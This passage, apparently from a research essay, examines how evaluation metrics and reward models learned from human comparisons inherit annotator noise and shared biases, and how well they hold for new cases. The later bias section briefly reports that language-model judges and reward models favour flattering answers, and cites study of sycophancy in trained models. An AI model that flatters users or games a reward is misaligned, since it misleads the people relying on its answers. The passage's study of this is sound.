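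The first test shows that the score can order the 72 images from one unfamiliar method. It doesn't directly show whether the score would place that method above or below the others, which is usually what someone with a new method needs to know. The network had also seen the other 11 methods' results for the same paintings, so it could have learned which paintings tend to give good results. Leaving out a style removes that help, so the correlation of 0.658 is reassuring.

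The separate questions also showed that when one image was better on style and the other on content, people's overall choice followed style 80.3% of the time. A single learned score would hide this. A practitioner who cares more about recognisable faces than about brushwork would therefore have good reason to use the content score instead of the overall one.

### Translation

Researchers in machine translation have trained metrics on human judgements for years. COMET and MetricX, two of the best known, are neural networks trained to predict the rating a person would give a translation, with as little squared error as possible. But annotators often disagree about ratings. Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, cite correlations between annotators of only 0.2 to 0.45 on Kendall's tau.

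They therefore trained a translation metric as a reward model. For two translations with ratings h⁺ and h⁻, where h⁺ is higher, the loss is

loss = −log σ( r⁺ − r⁻ − (h⁺ − h⁻) )

If the ratings differ by 2 points, a lead of 2 in the network's score gives the same loss as a tie would without the extra term. The network therefore has to score two translations further apart when their ratings differ more. This keeps some of the information about strength of preference that plain comparisons discard. The scores grew without limit during training, so Tan and Monz added a penalty for scores outside the range from −3 to 3.

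ReMedy and COMET start from the same pretrained network. ReMedy put 85.8% of pairs of translation systems in the right order, and COMET 82.8%. For individual translations, the figures were 55.4% and 54.5%. This is a fair test of the two losses, but it provides little evidence about whether people compare more reliably than they score (the second premise), because Tan and Monz made their pairs from existing ratings, as Minni and colleagues did with captions.

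The largest version of ReMedy ordered 91.2% of pairs of systems correctly but only 58.9% of pairs of individual translations. A system's score is an average over many sentences, so errors on single sentences tend to cancel out. A metric can therefore be reliable for ranking systems but quite unreliable for scoring individual translations.

### One score, two jobs

Gehrmann points out that the translation metric BLEURT was used first for evaluation and then for training. Its developers published it in 2020, it was included in an annual comparison of metrics, and in 2021 other researchers tried it as a reward for training translation models. ReMedy was used for both purposes from the start. Tan and Monz report consistent gains when they used it in place of another metric to train a translation model.

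These cases show that the same network can be a metric or a reward model. BLEURT's input, annotators and opacity stayed the same when its use changed. Only the last difference in the table above depends on how people use the score.

Using a score for training rather than evaluation still matters, because training selects the outputs that the score overrates. Suppose each output's score equals its true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaged over 1,000 outputs, the error is typically about 0.03, so the score is excellent for ranking models. But suppose a model writes ten equally good answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. Its average score rises by about 1.5, although its answers are no better. Averaging over more questions doesn't remove this increase, because nearly all the selected errors are positive.

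So BLEURT could fairly rank models that were not trained on it, but it could not independently evaluate a model trained to score well on it. The same would be true of a readable rule. If ecologists tuned their models to the published policy for carbon uptake, a high score on that policy would be weak evidence that the models had improved. Stiennon and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to judge the final summaries. Gehrmann recommends that researchers share methods between metrics and reward models but keep their uses separate.

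Research on reward models and research on evaluation metrics currently share little. In Gehrmann's analysis, citations between the two fields made up fewer than 10% of the papers cited. He also tested CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, on a test designed for reward models. It chose the better translation into Chinese 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger model. On translations from Chinese into English, it scored 59%, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. CometKiwi was therefore a useful baseline but not a general replacement.

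### Citations in place of judges

Expert comparisons are expensive, so some researchers use existing preferences instead. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a language model called Scientific Judge on 720,341 pairs of papers. Each pair has two papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and the label marks the one with more citations. The difference had to be at least 8 citations and at least 30% of the higher count. About 83% of the pairs are in physics.

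Scientific Judge reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, writes out some reasoning and names the paper it expects to have more citations. In training it earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It therefore has neither a Bradley–Terry loss nor a score for single papers. In the tests, an answer counts only if it stays the same when the papers swap places, so random guessing would score 25%. These are the results for the largest of the newer models:

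| What the label measures | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at the ICLR conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The model learned to predict citations and did slightly better than GPT-5.4 (81.6%) on the first test. The gains persisted when both papers were by the same author or covered very similar topics, so an author's fame or a broad topic's popularity can't fully explain them.

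However, citation counts don't record an expert's judgement of which of two papers is better. Researchers may cite a paper to credit a dataset they used, criticise a result or acknowledge a standard method. A useful software tool may receive thousands of citations, while a deeper result in a small field receives twenty. In one published example, the model correctly predicts that a paper on a training algorithm will be cited more than one on generating training data, partly on the grounds that algorithms are likely to stay relevant for longer. This is a sensible way to forecast citations, but it doesn't require judging the quality of either paper.

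Counts also make the third premise true automatically, because comparing counts can't produce circular preferences. Their absence is therefore no evidence that researchers share a single ordering of quality.

Tong and colleagues see the results on reviewers' scores and online attention as signs that the model learned something general about scientific value. The result on online attention could be explained equally well by the model having learned what attracts notice. Reviewers' scores are closer to expert judgement, but that test used only papers from the top and bottom 10% of each year's ratings, with a typical difference of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*, trained a smaller model on reviewers' own scores, and it ordered only 64.5% of pairs correctly when ranking papers submitted to the same conference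 in 2025. The models and tests differ, but the gap suggests how much easier it is to order pairs taken from the two extremes.

Tong and colleagues define taste in terms of long-term impact, but they counted citations to papers from 2025 only about seven to nineteen months after publication. They acknowledge that some important papers gain recognition late.

Tong and colleagues then used the judge to train Scientific Thinker, a model that proposes research ideas. The model writes several ideas for each starting paper, a small version of the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. For the final evaluation, they used three other language models to avoid grading the ideas with the same score used in training. By majority vote, these models preferred the trained version's idea to the untrained version's for 81.5% of 200 papers.

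Much of that improvement didn't depend on citations. When the researchers used the small judge before it had learned from citations, the resulting model still won 73.0% of the time. On more recent starting papers, the model won 83.0% of the time with the citation-trained judge and 70.5% with the earlier version, so learning from citations did help. But no researcher in the field compared the ideas, and nobody has carried them out. Asking specialists to choose between a few hundred pairs of ideas would be an inexpensive way to find out whether they share the three language models' preferences.

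## Whether the rule captures quality or the annotators

If specialists compared those research ideas, their choices would still depend on more than quality. Some might favour longer proposals or their own subfield, and some would answer differently a week later. The fourth premise is that a rule fitted to such choices ranks ideas by quality, not by the annotators' habits. Testing this requires separating the effect of quality on a judgement from these other effects.

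### The parts of a judgement

Suppose annotator a compares candidates i and j, and picks i whenever the difference D that they perceive is above zero:

D = (q_i − q_j) + (s_i − s_j) + (p_ai − p_aj) + o + ε

- q is the candidate's quality for a given purpose.
- s is a bias that all the annotators share, such as a liking for long answers.
- p_a is annotator a's own weighting, meaning how much more or less a values the candidate than the group does.
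- o is the effect of the display or the question, such as a habit of choosing the left side.
- ε is random error, which changes each time.

If researchers pool answers from many annotators and vary the order of the candidates, individual preferences (p_a) and order effects (o) largely average out. The fitted scores then estimate q + s, the candidate's quality plus the preferences the annotators share. More answers of this kind can't separate the two, because moving any amount from q to s leaves every prediction unchanged. Separating them requires other evidence, such as edited candidates or later outcomes.

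Majority voting works well when annotators make independent errors. If three such annotators are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two in 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five, it is right 83.7% of the time. But if the annotators all get the same 30% of pairs wrong, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many there are. These annotators agree with each other on every pair, while two with independent errors agree on only 58%, so the panel with less agreement produces more accurate majority labels.

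Adding annotators who share a bias can make the majority vote less accurate. Suppose answer A is better than B by 0.5, but B is longer, and the annotators' shared preference for length adds 0.9 to B's score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each annotator picks A with probability σ(−0.4), or 40%. The majority picks A 35% of the time with three annotators and about 2% of the time with 101.

### Answers that change on repetition

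Random error is the easiest part to measure, because researchers can ask the same person the same question again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in up to five ways, including the years of life they would gain and their time on the waiting list. The researchers analysed answers from 52 people, who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout varied to make them harder to recognise.

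On three easy pairs, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three pairs that divided the group, 12% to 14% of answers differed from the person's usual one. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will repeat their earlier answer only about 76% of the time.

Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, since people took longer over the unusual answers (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair). Changes were more common when the person's own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. This makes learning a criterion harder, because those pairs are also the most informative.

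Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate rule to each session. Two rules from the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 73% for rules from different people. The true gap is probably larger, because the rules used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, while those used to compare a person with themselves were fitted to one session each and so contained more fitting error. Even when a program followed a fixed rule perfectly, the rules fitted to its separate sessions agreed only 89% of the time.

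Judgements of chatbot answers can be even less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs, which makes the labels more reliable but also makes the test easier.

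The way answers are presented also affects annotators' judgements. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found a strong bias towards whichever answer came last, in both text and audio. Varying the order cancels most of this bias, but it doesn't remove the effect of the question's wording. "Which curve matches the observations better?" and "Which forecast would you trust to operate a flood gate?" can have different answers for the same pair.

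Averaging ratings from several people reduces random error. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.25, three raters reach 0.5 and nine reach 0.75. *Same Words, Different Judgments* reports similar results for audio, where moderate reliability takes three or four raters and good reliability costs about nine times as much as a single rater. Like Fleiss' kappa, reliability also rises when the raters share a bias.

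### Annotators who value different things

People can also be consistent and still disagree. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, 837 crowdworkers compared hypothetical programs that predicted which job applicants an employer would hire. The researchers used each participant's 20 choices to fit that person's weights for seven metrics, then sorted the participants into five clusters.

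The two largest clusters, with 377 and 368 people, had opposite priorities. One valued specificity, the share of rejected applicants whom the program predicted would be rejected, and the other valued precision, the share of predicted hires who were hired. Only the remaining 92 people had strong views on the three fairness metrics. If the two large clusters are real, a rule fitted to everyone would misleadingly make specificity and precision seem unimportant, because the clusters' opposite weights would nearly cancel.

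However, the clusters may partly be an artefact of the fitting. Specificity and precision both fall when a program wrongly predicts that someone will be hired. When two measures overlap like this, a fit to only 20 choices can easily give too much weight to one and too little to the other. Random errors alone would then tend to produce two groups of similar size with opposite weights. The two groups also had similar ages, incomes and education, as one would expect if the split were random. Asking the same people another 20 questions would show whether they fall into the same clusters.

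Individual taste is harder to predict than average taste. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* used 477 paintings that five people each rated for beauty and for how much they liked them. A neural network learned from about 140 paintings at a time, and the table gives the Spearman correlation between its predictions and the ratings of other paintings.

| | Average of five raters | One rater, trained on that rater | One rater, trained on the other four |
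|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, beauty | 0.594 | 0.384 | 0.316 |
| Abstract, liking | 0.502 | 0.258 | 0.176 |
| Representational, beauty | 0.617 | 0.330 | 0.385 |
| Representational, liking | 0.658 | 0.255 | 0.242 |

The average is easier to predict partly because averaging cancels out random errors, so the gap doesn't show how much tastes differ. For representational paintings, the other four raters' average predicted a person's ratings about as well as that person's own earlier ratings did. With so few examples per person, the network may have learned mainly what the raters had in common, which could be beauty or a shared fondness for something like bright colours.

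Differences between annotators also affect how confident we should be that the winning system is better. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated the output of eight text-generation systems on 290 items. If only these three people's opinions matter, the differences between the systems are far too large to be due to chance (the p-value is below 10⁻¹⁶). If the three are a sample of possible raters, the p-value is 0.76, because the raters' disagreements about which systems were good were larger than the average differences between the systems. Most evaluations are meant to hold for people outside the panel, so the second calculation is usually the right one. The same applies to pairwise comparisons when a few people supply most of the judgements.

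### Shared liking for length, lists and flattery

Several recent studies have looked for shared biases, and length is the most commonly suspected one. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers judge legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The lawyers preferred the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons. When they scored documents against expert-written rubrics instead, the higher level scored better only 54.2% of the time, and each evaluation took more than twice as long.

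But the better documents were also longer. The researchers therefore took 300 comparisons, rewrote the lower-quality document to reverse which one was longer, and asked lawyers to judge them again. If being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it, as they assumed, about 66% of its lead over a 50% win rate was associated with length. If the better document wins 67% of the time when it is longer, about 11 points of its 17-point lead would be associated with length and 6 with everything else. When it is shorter, it would win only 50 + 6 − 11, or 45%, of the time.

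The lawyers' preference for longer documents is only partly bias. A legal analysis that covers more exceptions is longer because it is more thorough, and the rewritten documents may have gained substance as well as words. Still, this preference may explain much of the apparent advantage of comparing over scoring in this study.

Clinicians also tend to prefer longer answers. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 comparisons by at least 736 clinicians of language models' answers to medical questions. In 5,168 of these, the clinician had also rated both answers on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. Clinicians rated their preferred answer as less accurate in only 2.1% of cases and as less harmless in only 4.0%, but in 19.8% of cases the preferred answer had no advantage on any safety criterion.

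The evidence for Elhassan and colleagues' conclusion that preference is a poor proxy for safety is mixed. In many of the 19.8%, both answers may have been safe, which would make it sensible to choose the clearer one. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, but an incomplete answer can also harm a patient. On the other hand, a clinician who likes an answer overall may rate it highly on everything, which would hide some contradictions. The most preferred model also received failing marks for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the next most preferred, though the models didn't all face the same cases. I would therefore check the failure rates as well before using a preference ranking to choose a medical system.

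Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, isolated one feature at a time by having a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite it again to take the feature out. They tested five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. The researchers also examined 2,500 pairs from the training data of several reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

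In the controlled pairs for flattery, by contrast, people chose the flattering version only about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Across the five features, the average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences. A learned criterion can therefore have a bias that its annotators don't share.

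*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of one dataset, in which agreeing with the user's views was among the best predictors of what people preferred. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets and found that preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and that the largest differences often came where agreeing was appropriate. An answer that agrees with the user is better when the user is right. The size of the bias toward longer answers also varies between datasets. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

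Correcting a bias without removing some quality is difficult. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the suspect feature always lost. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, which people do like. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two methods of correcting for length lowered a reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on questions where annotators favoured the longer answer.

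With a weighted sum, one can include length as a feature when fitting and then ignore its weight when scoring. This has the same drawback. If longer answers are more thorough and no other feature measures thoroughness, the length weight will include the effect of thoroughness, and ignoring that weight removes this effect from the score.

### One criterion or several

Some disagreements between annotators look like idiosyncrasy but come from differences in purpose. Suppose curve X gets the July peak of carbon uptake right but overstates the annual total by a fifth, while curve Y gets the total right but understates the peak by a fifth. An agronomist who wants to know how a crop is growing has good reason to prefer X, and a climatologist who needs the year's carbon balance has good reason to prefer Y. If 90% of each group choose accordingly, a panel of seven agronomists and three climatologists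 will give X about 66% of its votes. With three agronomists and seven climatologists, Y would get the 66%. A rule learned from these votes would therefore depend on how many of each were on the panel.

A disagreement is more likely to be an error if it disappears when an annotator answers again or learns something they had overlooked, and more likely to be legitimate if it persists and the annotator can explain what they would use the output for. The most direct test is to state the purpose in the question. If agronomists and climatologists agree once both are told to judge the annual carbon balance, they had been judging for different purposes, and it makes sense to learn one criterion for each. If they still disagree, at least one group may be wrong about which curve serves that purpose, and learning separate criteria would preserve the mistake.

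A single criterion can hide differences between topics, as public chatbot rankings show. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own questions. About 30% of the questions concerned programming and AI, and the models' ranking changed from topic to topic. The researchers built an interface that lets people choose how much each topic counts. A lawyer could use it to ignore the programming questions, but the votes on legal questions would still come from whoever happened to ask them.

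Some of the votes are probably noise. More than a thousand questions were only greetings such as "hi there", yet visitors picked a winner in 79% of those cases, compared with 72.5% across all questions.

Separate criteria need more data, since each group's weights are fitted only to its own answers. A sensible compromise is to give each group the weights w + d_g, where w is shared by everyone and d_g is the group's departure from it. A penalty keeps d_g small unless the answers clearly support a larger departure. If the departures don't improve predictions of answers left out of the fitting, one criterion is enough. I'd start with groups defined by purpose rather than a criterion for each person, because a few dozen answers from one person are rarely enough to tell a real preference from noise.

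### A rule that outperforms the expert

A strong reply to worries about unreliable annotators is that a rule copied from an expert can be better than the expert. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted weighted sums of personality-test scores to clinical psychologists' judgements of whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The formulas were generally more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes reviewed similar cases and argued that even formulas with equal weights often do better than experts.

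The reason is that the formula applies the expert's weights without the expert's inconsistency. Let J be the expert's judgement, M the formula's prediction of it and T the truth. If whatever the formula fails to predict about J is unrelated to T, then

corr(J, T) = corr(M, T) × corr(J, M)

If the formula has a correlation of 0.5 with the truth and 0.8 with the expert, and the part of the expert's judgement that the formula misses is unrelated to the truth, then the expert's correlation with the truth is 0.4, lower than the formula's. The expert can still do better than the formula if that part contains real knowledge, as when a hydrologist notices an oddity in a curve that none of the listed metrics captures.

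This strengthens the case for learned criteria a good deal. An annotator who changes 14% of their answers can still supply a useful rule, and a rule can deserve more trust than the people it came from. But the formula removes only the random error, ε. It copies the shared bias, which is part of the weights. In the earlier example, where a liking for length outweighs better quality, each annotator still picks the better answer 40% of the time because of random error. A rule with the same weights and no error would never pick it. Goldberg and Dawes could tell that the formulas were better because they could check them against a diagnosis or a later result. Without such a check, a rule's greater consistency is not evidence that it is more accurate.

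### Learning from institutions instead of individuals

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) propose avoiding individual judges altogether. They cite an analysis of 48 studies that found an average kappa of only 0.17 for agreement between journal reviewers. Journals still sort papers into a fairly stable hierarchy, so the researchers trained language models on the journals' decisions. They reduced each published paper to its research question and theoretical framing, without methods, results or names, and had the models predict which of four tiers its journal belonged to. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

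On 120 management papers, the best trained model was right 59.2% of the time. The members of a panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members were right 36.2% of the time on average, and they agreed with each other little more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.047). Their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the 89 papers where it wasn't tied. Eleven leading language models without this training averaged 31.1%. In the other seven fields, the best trained models scored between 55.0% and 85.5%.

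The models clearly learned something about where papers get published, but that isn't the same as judging research better than editors do. Unlike the editors, the models were trained on thousands of labelled examples. Journals also choose papers on their methods and results, which were not given to either the editors or the models. A model could do well by learning which topics and theories appear in which journals.

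Gong and colleagues argue against this last explanation on the grounds that untrained models stayed close to chance. But an untrained model hasn't learned which topics go with which tier, so its failure doesn't rule the explanation out. A better argument is that one trained model still reached 49.2% when it saw only a short statement of each idea, although another fell to 33.3%.

A journal's record averages over thousands of reviewers and editors, which removes most of p_a and ε but keeps s. The record may also add biases, such as favouring authors who know how to write for that journal. The researchers acknowledge that their models may inherit documented biases towards incremental work and dominant schools of thought. If every leading journal undervalues replications, a model trained on ten thousand of their decisions will undervalue them too. Like citation counts, these records are much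 more useful for predicting how a field will treat a paper than for finding out whether the field is right.

### Checks on a learned rule

Each part of the equation calls for a different check:

| Check | Part it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat questions in a later session | Random error | Mistakes a person makes every time |
| Swap the order of the candidates | Effect of position | Effects of the question's wording |
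| Hold out whole annotators | Individual weightings | Habits the whole panel shares |
| Match pairs on length, or reverse it | Shared liking for length | Biases nobody has thought of |
| Compare with later outcomes | Quality | Luck and other causes of the outcome |

Repeated questions should come days apart, with the order of each pair swapped, so that people don't answer from memory. The results also show how accurate any rule could be. If people match their own earlier answers 76% of the time on difficult pairs, a rule that always predicts their usual answer will be right about 86% of the time on those pairs, so a rule that is right 85% of the time has little room to improve.

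Holding out whole annotators matters because a random split of the answers puts the same people in both the training and the test data, so a rule can score well by learning their habits. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a version of this check that withholds one annotator's judgement of a pair and tests whether the strength of the others' preferences predicts it. The method needs a larger panel than the three experts in the ecological study by Cheng and colleagues, where holding one out would leave only two to learn from.

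In the lawyers' study, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others 66.2% of the time. Leaving out any one lawyer changed the overall result by less than a percentage point, so no single lawyer was responsible for the preference for better documents. But the lawyers' choices were also closely tied to length, which could not have been detected by leaving out one lawyer at a time.

To test whether a rule relies on length, researchers can edit the candidates or look for natural examples. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected 1,000 pairs from LMArena in which people preferred the shorter answer, and the other was at least 1.3 times as long with at least as much formatting. A rule that mostly rewards length will fail on such pairs. But because of how the pairs were selected, a rule that always picks the shorter answer would get them all right, so rules should also be tested on ordinary pairs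 of similar length.

Later outcomes are the only check in the table that doesn't depend on someone's opinion of the candidates, but many fields have no good outcomes to use. As Yang and colleagues point out, the facts or the law can decide a legal case regardless of how good the brief is. River forecasting is better placed, because with an archive of past forecasts and river levels, one could work out when a gatekeeper following each forecast would have closed the gate and how much flooding that would have prevented. If the forecasts that experts prefer don't lead to better decisions than the ones with lower RMSE, the experts' rule has probably captured what hydrologists think a good hydrograph looks like.

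## When a learned criterion holds for new cases

A rule can capture quality in every case its annotators judged and still fail on a new one. Suppose hydrologists compared simulations of Alpine rivers and sensibly gave most weight to the height of the snowmelt peak. A rule fitted to their choices would be little help with a desert river that is dry eleven months a year. The fifth premise, that the ordering holds outside the sample, can therefore be true of some new cases and false of others.

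### Six ways a case can be new

| What is new | Example in river modelling | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pair | Two familiar models that nobody has compared on this river | Leave out pairs at random |
| The system | A model built after the study | Leave out every pair that involves one system |
| The place or subject area | A river in another climate | Leave out whole regions or fields |
| The annotators | Forecasters from another agency | Leave out whole annotators |
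| The purpose | Closing a flood gate instead of planning a reservoir | Ask about the pairs again, stating the new purpose |
| How the candidate arose | A model tuned to score well on the rule | Tune one, then collect new judgements of it |

Researchers can test whether a learned criterion holds for new systems, places or annotators without collecting new data. They leave some of these out of training and test on them, which requires a record of where each judgement came from. Testing the criterion for a new purpose, or on candidates optimised to score well on it, requires new judgements.

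A random split of the pairs is the easiest test, but it covers only new pairs. With ten systems and 1,000 judgements, each system appears in about 200 of them. If the researchers set aside a random fifth, about 160 of those stay in the training data. Places and annotators also appear in both parts, so the test doesn't show whether the criterion holds for new systems, places or annotators.

A learned rule can score well on a random test set by recognising which system produced an output instead of assessing the output. In the blind test by Gauch and colleagues, one neural network won 86% of its comparisons, excluding ties. A rule that always picked that network's curves would be right about 86% of the time on those comparisons in a random test set, but it would be useless for judging a model outside the thirteen compared.

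*Dynamic Meta-Metrics* (2026), which learns how to weight existing translation metrics, uses both sorts of split. Its data come from the yearly contests of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). It sets aside about 20% of the text segments from each year from 2021 to 2024 for validation, so each contest supplies both training and validation data. The final test uses the texts and translations from the 2025 contest. A weighting that did well in validation but badly on the 2025 data would have been fitted to something peculiar to the earlier contests.

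How well a learned criterion holds for new cases can depend greatly on what was left out of training. The style-transfer score by Deng and colleagues agreed with people clearly better on an unfamiliar content image than on an unfamiliar style. Taillandier and Gaffuri's map rule made no more errors in a new area than on its training pairs.

### Equal features, opposite answers

Suppose a rule scores simulations as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ measures how well a simulation reproduces the height of the peak and x₂ how well it reproduces the total volume of water. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training candidate, the score is (w₁ + w₂)x₁, so the judgements can determine the sum of the weights but not how to divide it. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) fit equally well.

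Now consider a new pair, in which A has features (1, 0) and B has features (0, 1):

| Weights | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 27% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

More training pairs of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between the three rules, and neither would a random test set, because all three would have exactly the same accuracy on it. If the fitting includes a penalty on squared weights, as is common in logistic regression, the result will be (0.5, 0.5), because those weights have the smallest sum of squares. The predicted tie then comes from the penalty rather than the experts' judgements.

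Features are seldom exactly equal, but a close correlation causes much the same problem. Let ρ be the correlation between the two features' differences across the training pairs, and suppose both differences have the same spread. The estimate of w₁ − w₂ then has about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times the variance of the estimate of w₁ + w₂, which is 19 times when ρ = 0.9 and 199 times when ρ = 0.99. A study with plenty of data for ranking candidates like those it used can therefore have far too little to decide how much volume to give up for a better peak.

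Cao and Bayati discuss this problem for prediction models with many inputs, which can have very different structures yet do equally well in testing. They cite work on demand forecasting in which the model with the smallest error may imply that people buy more when the price goes up. Such a model might forecast sales well at the usual prices, but a manager couldn't safely use it to choose a new price.

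### What has to be true of a new pair

For a weighted sum, the possible sources of error on a new pair are easy to write down. Let Δ be the difference between the two candidates' measured features. Let v be the weights that the annotators applied in the study, ŵ the fitted weights and w the weights that suit the new case. Finally, let m be any difference in quality due to features that nobody measured. The true gap in quality is w·Δ + m, and the rule's estimate of it is ŵ·Δ. The error is therefore

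ŵ·Δ − (w·Δ + m) = (ŵ − v)·Δ + (v − w)·Δ − m

The rule picks the wrong candidate only when this error has the opposite sign to the true gap and is larger. Four conditions keep it small:

- **The right features are available.** This keeps m small. A missing feature does no harm as long as a measured one rises and falls with it, as length may with thoroughness, but the substitute fails on candidates where the two come apart.
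- **The training pairs vary the features separately.** Otherwise ŵ − v can be large in exactly the direction that matters for the new pair, as in the equal-features example.
- **The purpose is unchanged.** A reservoir planner's weights differ from a gatekeeper's, which makes v − w large even if the fitting was perfect.
- **The annotators could perceive the difference.** Hydrologists who can't see a one-day delay on a two-year plot will give timing no weight, although it may be crucial at the gate.

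More judgements of the same kind reduce only ŵ − v. They can't recover an unmeasured feature, change the purpose or reveal a hidden delay.

Cao and Bayati prove that if people do better than guessing by a fixed margin on every comparison, their method can estimate s weights to within ε, with a failure probability of at most δ, using a number of comparisons proportional to s log(1/(δε)). Halving ε then adds only a fixed number of comparisons per weight. But the assumption is demanding, because a precise estimate depends on close pairs, where people come closest to guessing. Cao and Bayati also point out that comparisons alone can adapt a model to a new task only if the task depends on the same features. Otherwise, somebody must first collect new labelled data to learn the features.

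### Translation metrics in unfamiliar subjects

COMET and similar translation metrics learn from WMT judgements, which cover news and other fairly general text. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested them on summaries of biomedical papers. Linguists with medical experience marked the errors in translations from 21 participants in an earlier contest, producing about 25,000 judgements in 11 language directions. On WMT text, the learned metrics agreed with people much better than formulas that count matching words or characters did. They lost most of that advantage on biomedical text, although COMET was still the best metric overall.

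Training on a fairly small number of new judgements helped. COMET's correlation (Kendall's tau) with the biomedical judgements rose from 0.287 with no biomedical training data to 0.313 with 1,000 judgements and 0.328 with 6,000, so the first 1,000 provided more than 60% of the improvement.

Extra training on biomedical text for COMET's underlying language model did not improve COMET. It did improve BERTScore, which can use the same language model but is not trained on human judgements. COMET's weakness therefore seems to come from what it learned from the WMT judgements, not from the language model.

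The comparison between the two subjects was imperfect because Zouhar and colleagues measured each learned metric's lead over the simple formulas, which assumes that the formulas work equally well on both. The systems and annotators also differed, and 72% of the biomedical segments contained no errors, compared with 45% in the WMT data. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) criticised the earlier study for several of these problems and designed one that avoids them. For each language pair, the same annotators judged the same six translation systems on news, on medical regulatory documents and on log entries by shift workers in chemical and pharmaceutical plants.

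The metrics looked nearly as good as people because they were compared with unreliable individual judgements. On single segments, their agreement with people was often within 0.04 of the agreement between annotators. But much of the disagreement between annotators was noise, and averaging several annotations raised agreement between annotators by up to 0.11. On the plant logs, agreement between annotators reached 0.96, while the metrics often reached only about 0.8.

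The problems were worst for metrics trained on human scores. A language model prompted to act as a judge, without that training, was more robust. This result is more convincing because the plant logs are private, so they could not have been in the language model's training data. The metrics also rated translations in unfamiliar subjects too low, by as much as 0.37 on a normalised scale, so comparing average scores across subjects could make a system look worse at chemistry than it is.

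Learned metrics are more fragile in some respects but not all. *REBEAL* (2026) damaged human translations in seven ways and measured how often a metric failed to score the clean version higher. The failure rate was 7% to 8% for two large learned metrics and 15% for both BERTScore and chrF, a formula that compares short strings of characters. Nearly all of that difference came from swapping names and other entities, where chrF failed 98% of the time and the learned metrics failed 23% to 27% of the time. When the damaged text was in the wrong language, the learned metrics failed 12% to 14% of the time, while chrF rarely or never failed.

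New cases can also be unfamiliar because of their language. Lavie and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that robustness across many languages remains a major challenge.

### New conferences and new purposes

Zheng and colleagues trained their paper-ranking model on submissions to the ICLR conference, then applied it to 500 papers from each of five other conferences. The table shows the gap in percentile rank between the better and worse groups of papers. If these are gaps between averages, a gap of g points means that a random paper from the better group has a (50 + g)% chance of outranking a random one from the worse group.

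| Conference | Groups | Gap | Better paper ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | Accepted, rejected | 18.5 | 68–69% |
| NeurIPS | Accepted, rejected | 15.9 | 66% |
| EMNLP | Main conference, "Findings" | 11.4 | 61% |
| NAACL | Main conference, "Findings" | 8.9 | 59% |
| ACL | Main conference, "Findings" | 5.2 | 55% |

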